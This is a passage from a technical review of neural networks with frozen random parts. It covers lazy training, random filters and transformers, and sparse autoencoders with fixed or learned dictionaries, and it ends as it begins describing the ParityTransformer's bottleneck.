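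The gradient ∇h(w₀) depends on the input but stays fixed during training, so its entries act as frozen features and the weight changes w − w₀ act as the readout. The approximation stays accurate if the weights move only a short distance. One way to ensure this is to start with an output of zero and multiply the network's output by a large number α. The weights then have to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in the output, so the features change little. Very wide networks can become lazy for a similar reason. Dividing the sum of m neurons by √m makes training lazy as m grows, but the neurons keep moving if the sum is divided by m instead.

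In feature learning, by contrast, the reading weights change enough for neurons to detect new features. Chizat and colleagues used 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs to train a network of 50 neurons to imitate a network of three. As they increased the size of the starting weights, training became lazier and the error on new inputs rose.

They saw a larger effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained widened versions of two standard image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet, both normally and with α set to ten million. They compared these with published results for two other kinds of frozen feature. One was a scattering network, a hand-designed network that filters an image with fixed wavelets (small wave patterns of different sizes and orientations), takes absolute values, repeats the process and averages the results.

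| Features | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Lazy ResNet | 56.7% |
| Lazy VGG-11 | 61.7% |
| Scattering network | 82.3% |
| Random features | 84.2% |
| Normally trained VGG-11 | 89.7% |
| Normally trained ResNet | 91.0% |

Learned features scored highest, but freezing alone doesn't explain why the lazy networks scored so far below the other frozen features. The lazy networks reached only 55–61% accuracy even on their training images, although they had more than enough weights to fit them all. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to a badly conditioned problem, in which some combinations of features are so weak that training takes extremely long to use them. The scores for the scattering network and the random features also come from training without altered copies of the images, which puts them at a slight disadvantage in the comparison with the normally trained networks.

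Lazy training also complicates comparisons between fixed and learned dictionaries. If the learned directions hardly move from their random starting values, a tie between the two is weak evidence about whether learning helps. Experimenters should check how far the learned directions moved.

### Rebuilding filters from random ones

The picture changes when a frozen layer has trainable layers around it. Image networks give the clearest example, because it reduces to linear algebra. A convolutional layer slides small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across an image. Many networks follow this with a 1 × 1 convolution, which ignores neighbouring pixels and only forms weighted sums of the filters' outputs. If there is nothing between the two layers, a weighted sum of outputs equals the output of one filter that is the same weighted sum of the original filters:

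c₁(F₁ ∗ x) + c₂(F₂ ∗ x) = (c₁F₁ + c₂F₂) ∗ x

where ∗ stands for convolution. A 3 × 3 filter for one input channel contains nine numbers, so nine linearly independent random filters can be combined into any other such filter. This is the same relabelling that lets a trainable matrix absorb a change of feature directions.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, froze all the spatial filters of several standard networks at their random starting values. On CIFAR-10, networks with 1 × 1 convolutions after the spatial ones lost 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy, while the others lost at least 16 points. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, networks with 1 × 1 convolutions lost 3 to 8 points, while ResNet-18, which lacks them, lost 35. The networks with 1 × 1 convolutions may have lost some accuracy because they usually apply normalisation and an activation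 function before those convolutions, so the identity above does not hold exactly.

To test this, Gavrikov and Keuper built a small network with nothing between the random filters and the mixing layer, and gave it E times as many filters as the original. A full filter has nine numbers for every input channel, so if a layer has equally many input and output channels, E = 9 provides enough random filters to rebuild any filter exactly. At E = 8, the frozen networks overtook networks with the same mixing layers but trainable filters. At E = 128, the frozen version reached 91.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.39% for the trainable version and 91.60% for the original network. The frozen version's lead over the original is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and it did not beat the original on ImageNet. Still, freezing the filters clearly did not prevent the network from learning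 useful functions, and Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that it even mildly reduced overfitting.

A designer could also freeze filters with simple, known shapes instead of random ones. *Depthwise* convolutions apply one filter to each channel separately, and 1 × 1 layers do all the mixing between channels. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) fits simple formulas to eight filters from trained networks of this type and aims to replace the learned filters with them. Each formula has at most two adjustable numbers, such as the width of a blur. The formulas describe one blur, one sharpening filter and six edge detectors that measure horizontal or vertical differences in a blurred image. Someone could have written these formulas before training, but the choice of these eight came from trained networks.

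### Random transformers with trained embeddings

A harsher test keeps everything between a transformer's first and last layers random. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the attention and MLP blocks at their starting values. They trained only the input vectors for tokens and positions, and the output matrix that turns the final vector into a prediction. With two layers and a width of 1,024, the network reached 100% accuracy on all four algorithmic tasks: addition modulo 199, looking up a value that appeared earlier in the input, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance.

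They then froze some of the remaining parts, which shows where the ability came from:

| Trained parts | Modular addition | Lookup | Ten-digit addition | Parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Token and position vectors | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Token vectors and output matrix | 100% | 98.5% | 48.5% | 100% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

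Training only the output matrix makes the transformer a random-features model, which was nearly perfect on none of the tasks. When only the input vectors were trained, the transformer was nearly perfect on three. The frozen blocks are nonlinear, so they compute different things in different regions of their input space. Zhong and Andreas found that training moves the inputs into a small subspace where the random blocks already compute something close to what the task requires. In modular addition, for example, the token vectors formed circles, as they do in fully trained networks.

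This works only if the network is much larger than the computation requires. At a width of 16, random transformers scored 1.3% on modular addition, while fully trained ones scored 97.2%. When Zhong and Andreas trained random transformers to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32.

Tasks that need a lot of stored information were also much harder for random transformers. On a table of arbitrary associations, a random transformer memorised 4.5% of the entries, while a fully trained one of the same size memorised 80.5%. The random transformer had fewer trainable weights, but it also stored less information per trainable weight, 0.41 bits compared with 2.88. On short children's stories, a random transformer with about 10 million trainable weights reached a loss of 2.64, roughly what a fully trained transformer achieved with 0.7 million.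 Larger fully trained transformers reached 1.35. The random transformer's sentences were mostly grammatical, but its stories made little sense.

### Freezing one part of each block

Freezing only one part of each block is less drastic. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared three ways to do this. In attention, each token's vector h is multiplied by a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, and token i attends to token j according to the score (Qhᵢ) · (Khⱼ). One of their models freezes Q and K at random values but trains everything else, including the vectors h. Another freezes the MLPs. The third, MixiT, replaces the scores with a fixed random pattern that doesn't depend on the input.

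| Model | Repeated lookup | Lookup | Loss on web text | Bits stored per trainable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 99.99% | 100% | 3.05 | 2.98 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 96.7% | 97.0% | 3.16 | 2.25 |
| Frozen MLPs | 99.9% | 100% | – | 1.13 |
| MixiT | 48.6% | 11.2% | 4.08 | 2.18 |

With frozen queries and keys, earlier layers can still control the scores by changing what they write into h. The model formed induction heads this way, which are attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and retrieve what followed it. Layers can't change where MixiT attends by what they write, so it failed at lookup. It solved tasks that need no search, such as ten-digit addition, with 100% accuracy, and it classified restaurant and business reviews as positive or negative slightly better than the fully trained model.

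Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with frozen random queries and keys can approximate any continuous function of a token sequence whose output at each position depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The theorem applies to inputs within a bounded region and doesn't limit how many heads the layer needs, so it is consistent with the large requirements that Yehudai and Shamir found. In practice, freezing the queries and keys raised the loss from 3.05 to 3.16, which means the model was about 12% more uncertain about each next token. On Wikipedia text the loss rose more, from 2.78 to 3.07.

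Frozen MLPs showed the opposite pattern, with almost perfect lookup but poor memorisation. This fits the results for random features. A frozen MLP's neurons fire for arbitrary combinations of inputs, and the trainable parts around them have to use those combinations to store each association.

Depth creates a further problem if entire blocks are random. On ten-digit addition, the accuracy of a random transformer fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight. Dong and colleagues attribute this to each random block making the vectors of different tokens more alike, until later layers can no longer distinguish them. MixiT scales its random pattern to prevent this, and its accuracy stayed at 100% with 16 layers.

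The same problem may partly explain a less favourable result in *Borrowed Geometry* (2026), which compares a random six-layer transformer with six frozen layers from the trained language model Gemma 4 31B. On copying, the random layers scored about 0.28–0.31, where lower is better, and the trained layers scored 0.18. On addition, the scores were 0.38 and 0.21. On a third task, the model with random layers never did better than chance in 50,000 training steps. Both sets of layers were frozen, so the trained layers' advantage must come from the functions they learned beforehand.

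Frozen random parts are also useful for fine-tuning, where the network around them already has good features. The common method LoRA leaves a trained weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction BA, where A reads r directions from the input and B writes r directions to the output. VeRA, introduced in 2023, freezes A and B at random values and learns only a scale for each of the r directions and each output coordinate. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA with r = 16 trains 131,072 numbers, while VeRA with r = 256 trains 4,352. A random 256-dimensional space contains on average only a sixteenth of the squared length of any given reading direction, so VeRA usually can't reproduce a specific correction and depends on many different corrections being about equally useful. RandLoRA, a successor, adds up many frozen products with separate trainable scales, so the correction is no longer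 confined to one small subspace.

### What has to stay trainable

Freezing part of a network is safest when there are trainable weights both before and after it. The earlier weights must be able to change the frozen part's input, and the frozen part must respond to those changes without erasing the differences between inputs. Training only a readout is much weaker, because the readout can combine the frozen features but can't change when any of them fires. A readout is enough if the frozen features already span what the task needs, as nine independent filters do for a 3 × 3 patch, but for general functions in many dimensions, the number of features required quickly becomes impractically large.

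The weights after the frozen part should include at least a linear map that can recombine its outputs, preferably before any activation function acts on them. Tasks that require a lot of memorised information also need trainable MLPs or a similar store somewhere in the network. Even then, the frozen part may need extra width, as the random transformers did.

The lower bounds for random features don't apply to a fixed dictionary with a trained encoder before it and trained layers after it, because this setup meets both main conditions for avoiding them. They would apply if the encoder were a single frozen random layer reading the raw input and only a linear readout were trained. Even with trained layers on both sides, the dictionary's null space and, in some architectures, its angles still constrain the network.

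The frozen part needs trainable weights before it, except when the inputs are tokens. Each token can have a distinct code, which later layers can learn to interpret. In the smaller experiments of *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), frozen codes gave a perplexity of 2.36, compared with 2.44 for learned vectors.

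## Fixed against learned dictionaries on networks already trained

Researchers can compare fixed and learned dictionaries with little compute by fitting two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the same trained network. The SAEs have the same size and sparsity, but training adjusts the directions in only one of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and reported that SAEs with frozen random parts nearly matched fully trained ones on several standard tests. However, their main figures come from different kinds of freezing, and the kind used in the two closest matches still let the directions move considerably.

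### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues began with artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, to match the data's size and sparsity. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE direction was above 0.8.

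Two popular types of SAE are BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each feature. When all the features were equally common, they explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, where the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000, the explained variance rose to 71%. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU 225 (7%).

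The 9% overstates the failure, because almost all the recovered features were common. If they were exactly the 297 most common, they would account for about 60% of all feature activity. TopK, a simpler type that keeps a fixed number of features for each vector, recovered far more of the features. On a separate artificial benchmark with 20 active features, the average cosine between a true feature and the nearest learned direction was 0.64 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. Some of the failure therefore comes from particular training methods.

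The version with equally common features is more damaging, since the SAEs reconstructed the data fairly well with almost entirely wrong directions. Simple geometry explains how. Of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the 20 closest to any given vector have an average squared cosine of about 0.08 with it. If n random directions have an average squared cosine of c² with a vector, a suitably scaled sum of them explains a share of roughly

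nc² / (nc² + 1 − c²)

of its squared length. With n = 20 and c² = 0.08, this is 63%. A dictionary that had never seen the data would have done nearly as well as the trained SAEs, so the explained variance says very little here about whether the directions are right.

### Freezing parts of an SAE on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on activations from layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 features and trained on 500 million tokens of web text. They compared ordinary training with three restricted versions:

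- A frozen decoder keeps every feature direction at its random start, while the encoder learns when each feature fires.
- A frozen encoder reads the activations along fixed random vectors. Training can adjust the firing thresholds and the decoder's directions.
- A near-frozen decoder (they call it "soft-frozen") lets each direction move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

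Besides explained variance, they used three tests. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature from the passages that activate it most, and a second model uses that description to separate 50 activating passages from 50 others, so guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best predicts a labelled property, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that feature. Causal editing swaps feature strengths between tokens to try to change one fact without changing others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

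The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active features. It includes two versions of the frozen decoder, with random directions drawn either uniformly or with the same covariance as the real activations. Matching the covariance puts more directions where the activations vary most.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
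|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Near-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, matched covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The abstract reports three near-ties: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The interpretability result (0.88 in the main text) and the editing result came from the near-frozen decoder, while the probing result came from the fully frozen decoder with matched covariance. No single restricted SAE achieved all three results, and choosing the best of several variants for each test biases the comparison in the restricted group's favor.

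JumpReLU SAEs followed the same pattern. With 160 active features, they explained 0.85 of the variance when fully trained, 0.79 with a near-frozen decoder and 0.58 with a fully frozen one.

### Firing rules survive better than directions

The frozen decoder with matched covariance nearly tied with the trained SAE on single-feature probing but was much worse at editing, scoring 0.554 against 0.720. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, because it never changes the intended fact and always preserves the others. The frozen decoder's improvement over that baseline was therefore only about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

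The two tests measure different parts of a feature. Probing uses only the feature strengths, so it depends on the encoder, which was free to learn. In editing, the SAE must also write the changed strengths back into the residual stream. The later layers learned which directions to use before the SAE existed, and a random direction usually has little effect on them. Poorer reconstruction may also explain some of the lost editing ability, but the pattern is what one would expect if fixing the directions did little harm to the feature functions and made the features hard for an already trained network to use.

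Geometry also seems to account for most of the fully frozen decoder's explained variance, which is about what random directions would achieve on any vectors. For the 160 closest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the formula above gives 0.41. The uniform frozen decoder reached 0.43 at layer 12 and 0.40 at layer 19. For Llama-3-8B, which has a wider residual stream and an SAE with 131,072 features, the formula gives 0.30 and the SAE reached 0.27.

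Freezing the encoder is stricter, since random vectors then largely determine what makes its features fire. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7 for interpretability. This is consistent with the poor performance of random features on raw inputs, because here the random vectors are applied to activations from layer 12 of a trained model. Earlier layers have already computed properties such as sentiment, and with 73,728 random vectors, some will align with such a property by chance.

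At layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 for editing, and the restricted ones scored about 0.49 to 0.51. In Llama, the trained SAEs reached only 0.53. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that layer 12 is the informative case for editing because these other scores are so close to 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues also published significance tests for 30 comparisons between trained and restricted SAEs. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on single-feature probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each variant had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

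### How much freedom a cosine of 0.8 leaves

Korznikov and colleagues treat the near-frozen decoder as close to random. One reason is that a JumpReLU SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most directions had hardly moved. This resembles lazy training. They also calculate that a given direction has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with one of the 73,728 random starting directions.

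That calculation is right, but a direction can be useful without such close alignment. A near-frozen direction can take the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random start and u is any unit vector perpendicular to it. Training can choose u freely. If a later layer reads along u, it receives 0.6 of the feature's strength from the learned part. The random part typically adds only 0.8/√2,304, or about 0.017, roughly one thirty-sixth of the useful contribution.

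Several features can also combine to match u more closely than any one of them does. If four near-frozen features share the same u and fire equally strongly, their learned parts add up to a length of 2.4, while their nearly perpendicular random parts add up to 1.6. Their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with u, compared with 0.6 for each feature alone.

A tighter limit leaves less freedom, but not much less editing ability:

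| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |

Korznikov and colleagues take the stable scores as evidence that the tests are insensitive to learned directions. But even at a cosine of 0.95, the learned component can be about 15 times larger than a typical random overlap. The editing score fell to around 0.56 only when the learned component was removed altogether, which suggests the test is quite sensitive to whether the directions can be trained at all.

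A follow-up, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), tracked how far the directions moved. When free to move, they didn't stay near their starting points, and their median cosine with them was 0.231. When the cosine had to stay at or above 0.8, the median was 0.800, so about half the directions or more had moved as far as allowed. On a measure based on switching features off, the trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one and 1.19 times as high as the near-frozen one. The paper attributes most of the trained dictionary's advantage to the encoder. But the near-frozen decoder had also learned something, so this comparison probably credits the encoder with some of the directions' contribution.

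The best evidence against fully random directions comes from a test on a known circuit in a language model. When a sentence mentions two people and one of them gives something away, the circuit helps the model name the other as the recipient. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports an experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which an SAE with a frozen random decoder was much worse than trained SAEs at controlling this circuit through a few features. This is consistent with the frozen decoder's poor editing score at layer 12.

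### Interpretability scores on random networks

Automatic interpretability scores have a more basic weakness, because SAEs can score well even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights, some of which kept the trained token embeddings. The SAEs learned normally in every case.

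They asked a language model to describe 100 features per SAE and to judge from each description whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model but were further apart for smaller ones. As a control, they gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that the same word had no consistent representation. The scores then fell almost to chance.

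This control suggests a likely explanation. A random transformer receives the same vector each time a token appears, and it doesn't erase the differences between tokens. Multiplying the input by a random matrix keeps its sparse features but changes their directions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear layers can also make data look sparser than it was, but they didn't determine which effect matters more in language models.

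A feature that fires on a single token is easy to describe and predict, so it earns a high score. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it tended to stay low. They explicitly don't conclude that SAEs on trained networks find only what random networks contain.

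Researchers had seen much of this before. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* quoted an experiment in which Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its features fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file", and they couldn't make sense of most of the others. The commenter added that all three random-model features shown in an early version of Heap and colleagues' paper were single-token features. In another reply, a commenter blamed the evaluation method and predicted that features from random networks would prove much worse on closer inspection.

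Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared two SAEs trained in the same way, one on the small language model SmolLM2-135M and one on a copy with random weights. It measured how unevenly each dictionary's directions cover the space, on a scale where the lowest value is 1. The values were 1.004 to 1.007 for the random copy and higher for the trained model in all ten layers tested. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that training an SAE doesn't automatically produce uneven directions. Nalagatla and colleagues repeated their test on randomly initialised models, searching for 175 concepts in the signs of coordinates. With a detection threshold of 0.75, they found none in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B and 11 in Mistral 7B. Guessing would give an overall score of 0.5, and the models scored 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights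 and 0.76 to 0.84 after training.

Average interpretability scores can also miss differences between SAEs on a trained network. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on large weights to SAEs for Pythia-70M. This roughly doubled the success rate of steering the model, while the mean interpretability score hardly changed. Averages over randomly chosen features count rare, unimportant features as much as important ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns.

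Learned features tend to do better in tests that put the features to use. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) tried to explain features by their effects on a model's output instead of by what activates them. The effects of trained features were easier to explain in later layers, but those of random directions were uninterpretable even there. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), a trained SAE with 131,072 features beat a random dictionary of the same width at matching entries between biomedical vocabularies, by 0.10 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 means the right match always comes first. The random dictionary also did worse than the original activations. However, its sparsity was similar to the SAE's only on average, and 11% of its features never fired in the calibration sample, so part of its disadvantage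 may come from poorly set thresholds.

Both of these random dictionaries had random encoders, so their results don't isolate how much performance is lost by fixing only the directions. Matching a trained SAE is also not a very high standard. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites studies in which ordinary logistic regression beat SAE features at classification and simple prompting beat them at steering.

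### Fixing only which coordinates a feature uses

A designer can fix part of each feature's direction before training and learn the rest. Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly assigns each feature a few coordinates of the residual stream and fixes its other entries at zero. Training sets the values at the assigned coordinates, and the encoder and decoder use the same direction for each feature. The fixed pattern is called an expander mask if every small group of features covers many different coordinates. This limits how often features share coordinates and, under further conditions, guarantees that no two sparse sets of feature strengths produce the same activation. The guarantee motivates the design, but the trained SAEs did not meet those conditions, so it is less useful for explaining their results.

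The largest model tested was Qwen2.5-3B, which has 2,048 dimensions. Its SAEs had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. The small decoder, with seven coordinates per feature, has 114,688 learned values, 293 times fewer than the 33.6 million in a full decoder. Mendoza-Smith measured how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. A score of 1 means no increase in loss, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than replacing every activation with zero. At layer 12, the small decoder scored 0.828, which is 84% of the full decoder's 0.983.

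The difference in loss is large. The model's loss is 2.29 with its own activations and 15.98 with zeros in their place, so a score of 0.828 corresponds to a loss of about 4.6, and 0.983 to about 2.5. Such a small decoder can't easily do better, because 64 active features with seven coordinates each can affect at most 448 of the 2,048 coordinates on any token. On Llama-3.2-1B, only 61–63% of the full decoder's score remained.

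Much smaller dense dictionaries did as well or better for the same number of learned values:

| Decoder | Learned values | Score on Qwen2.5-3B | Score on Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 features, 30 coordinates each | 492,000 | 0.894 | 0.707 |
| 240 features, all coordinates | 492,000 | 0.906 | 0.767 |
| 16,384 features, 102 coordinates each | 1.67 million | 0.919 | 0.758 |
| 816 features, all coordinates | 1.67 million | 0.945 | 0.873 |

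Weak encoders explain part of this gap. When Mendoza-Smith replaced them with orthogonal matching pursuit, the larger expander dictionary still scored lower than the dense one, but the one with 30 coordinates per feature scored slightly higher on Qwen (0.914 against 0.909) and slightly lower on Llama (0.765 against 0.772). The dense dictionaries also have fewer features than the stream has dimensions, so they compress activations well but can't separate thousands of different properties. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, expander dictionaries beat dense ones with the same number of learned values by 0.10 to 0.21.

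Another experiment on Pythia-70M shows more directly how much choosing coordinates at random lowers the score. Mendoza-Smith took a trained dense SAE, kept the 200 largest of each feature's 512 entries, and retrained those values. This dictionary scored 0.934, compared with 0.902 for random coordinates and 0.947 for the full dictionary. Learning which coordinates to use therefore closed about 70% of the gap, but it required a second round of training. Using different coordinates for different features also matters. When many features had to use the same 200 coordinates, the proportion of features that never fired rose from 0.7% to 6.2%.

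Two language models rated how well the passages activating each feature fit together, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features with 200 coordinates averaged 3.72 and ordinary SAE features averaged 3.59, a difference well within the error for 25 features of each kind. Features with seven coordinates averaged 2.83.

Mendoza-Smith also compared when features fired, which is a fairer test of relabelling than comparing directions. With 200 coordinates per feature, about 60% of the expander SAE's features had no close match in the dense SAEs, compared with 68% between two dense SAEs with different random starts. This restriction therefore had no more effect than another random start. With seven coordinates per feature, the unmatched share rose to about 85%, so the tighter restriction did change which features the SAE found.

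### If the network can adapt

All these experiments fit a dictionary to a network whose directions were already set by training. If the network represents French along one direction, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's stream will typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it, and the 160 closest together would reproduce only about 41% of its squared length. A network trained around the dictionary could write French along one of the fixed directions, and later layers could learn to read it there. That network would need only one active feature to represent French, which the fitted SAE represents poorly even with 160.

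The frozen decoder's low editing scores are therefore weak evidence about dictionaries fixed before training. They reflect a mismatch between the SAE's directions and the ones that later layers already use, and joint training could remove much of it. The probing scores are more relevant, because they show that an encoder can learn useful firing rules even when its decoder's directions are random. But the properties it detects were already present in the activations of a network trained without any restriction, and a network with a fixed dictionary from the start might learn different ones.

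The loss measured after inserting a fixed-dictionary SAE into a trained network is an upper limit on the best loss achievable if all the other weights could then train as well, because they could always stay as they are. Fitting a dictionary afterwards can therefore overestimate how much a fixed dictionary at that layer raises the loss, but can't underestimate it, as long as the network, the SAE's size and its sparsity stay the same. This limit applies to the best possible weights, which training from scratch may not find. It also doesn't cover a network with a bottleneck in every layer, where errors could build up.

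It also doesn't limit the gap between fixed and learned dictionaries, because a network trained around a learned dictionary would improve too. The learned dictionary's directions could still have an advantage, since training could adapt their shared components and null space to the data.

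## A transformer with a fixed algebraic dictionary in every layer

Mack and colleagues published the ParityTransformer in July 2026. It is the most direct test of training a network around a fixed dictionary from the start. The model is a GPT-2-style language model with a sparse bottleneck in front of every MLP, and the bottleneck's directions come from their parity code. They hypothesize that any nearly orthogonal overcomplete dictionary, used as a sparse bottleneck, will lead a network to develop interpretable features. If they are right, a designer can choose the directions purely for speed.

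### Learned codebooks

Earlier work also put sparse bottlenecks inside language models. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted a learned list of vectors, called codes, after the attention heads or MLPs of trained transformers. At each of these points, the network replaces the activation with the unweighted sum of the k codes closest to it by cosine similarity, so each code is either on or off. They then fine-tuned the whole network with an extra loss term that kept the codes close to the activations they replaced.

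Tamkin and colleagues first tried this on number sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. The MLP layers had only 128 dimensions, but many codes each fired for one particular state. These codes identified their states with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons at the same recall. When they replaced one state's codes with another's in the MLP layers, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state. With one active code at each point, 64% of the model's transitions were valid, compared with 97% for the original model without the bottleneck. With 128 active codes, 96% were valid.

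The price was also visible in a language model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles:

| Bottleneck | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| After attention heads, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| After attention heads, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| After MLPs, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| After MLPs, in 16 groups, k = 64 | 2.57 | 48.5% |

An ordinary model with 160 million parameters had a loss of 2.72, so the tightest attention bottleneck raised the loss about as much as removing 60% of the parameters. A sparse bottleneck can evidently raise a network's loss substantially even when the network learns all the directions, although the lack of strengths probably made this bottleneck more restrictive than necessary.

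Wide codebooks are also slow, because the network has to compare every activation with every code. A designer can save work by arranging the features in a hierarchy and scoring only the children of features that are already active. With learned directions, memory access limits the time this saves. A graphics processor (GPU) has to fetch each direction from its main memory, which is slow compared with multiplying, and the fetch is worthwhile only if many tokens in the batch use that direction. A rare feature may fire on only one. The ParityTransformer instead regenerates each direction from its index on the GPU, so a rare feature takes no longer to score than a common one.

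### One pass through the bottleneck

The smaller ParityTransformer with three levels has a 1,024-dimensional stream and 131,072 features per layer. The bottleneck selects 112 of these features for each token.

The first-level features are the 1,024 coordinate axes. Each feature's score is a single coordinate, so this level takes almost no compute. The bottleneck keeps the 16 features with the largest absolute scores.

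Each of these 16 has 256 children on the second level. To find a child, the bottleneck XORs the parent's index with one of 256 fixed binary strings, called generators. The generators are random, but every parent uses the same ones. This gives up to 4,096 candidates out of about 32,000 second-level features, and the bottleneck keeps the best 32. Those 32 become the parents of up to 8,192 third-level candidates, and the bottleneck keeps 64 of them. In total, it scores about a tenth of the dictionary.

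The parity code makes scoring the children cheap, because combining two indices by XOR multiplies their sign patterns entry by entry. If sᵢ is the parent's pattern of +1s and −1s, and γⱼ is the pattern of generator j, the child's score is

(1/√d) (sᵢ ⊙ γⱼ) · x = (1/√d) γⱼ · (sᵢ ⊙ x)

where ⊙ stands for entrywise multiplication. The bottleneck therefore flips the signs of x according to the parent's pattern and multiplies the result by a matrix whose rows are the 256 generator patterns. All parents on a level share that matrix, so the GPU can do the work as one large matrix multiplication.

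For example, suppose x = (0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 4, 1, 0) in the eight-dimensional code from earlier. The sixth entry is the largest, and because the numbering starts at 0, it belongs to feature 5. With generator 8, the child is 5 ⊕ 8 = 13. Flipping the signs of x by pattern 5, (+ − + − + + − −), gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 4, −1, 0). The inner product with pattern 8, (+ − + − + − + −), is −1 − 4 − 1 = −6, and dividing by √8 gives −2.12. This equals the inner product of x with direction 13, which the bottleneck computes without looking up that direction.

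Unlike in most search trees, a high score for a parent is almost no evidence that its children are worth checking, because the directions of parents and children are nearly perpendicular. The earlier layers have to learn to write a child feature together with one of its parents. On the second level, each feature has only about eight possible parents among the 1,024 axes and can't fire unless at least one of them is active.

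Before each ranking, the bottleneck standardizes each feature's score by subtracting a running average of that feature's past scores and dividing by their running standard deviation, counting only the times when the feature was a candidate. In early experiments, up to 90% of the features stopped firing without this step, and none did with it. Load balancing, the usual remedy in mixtures of experts, makes all experts fire about equally often, which Mack and colleagues wanted to avoid because they expect many useful features to be rare.

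The decoder then adds up the chosen directions, each multiplied by its standardized score, and rescales the sum to the length of the original vector. They found that rescaling made training more stable. The MLP receives only this reconstructed vector.

Scores can be negative. Mack and colleagues found that the positive and negative activations of one index usually correspond to unrelated concepts, so they count the two signs as separate features in their interpretability tests. The network's features therefore include pairs of exactly opposite directions, which the bare parity code lacks.

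### What the bottleneck fixes

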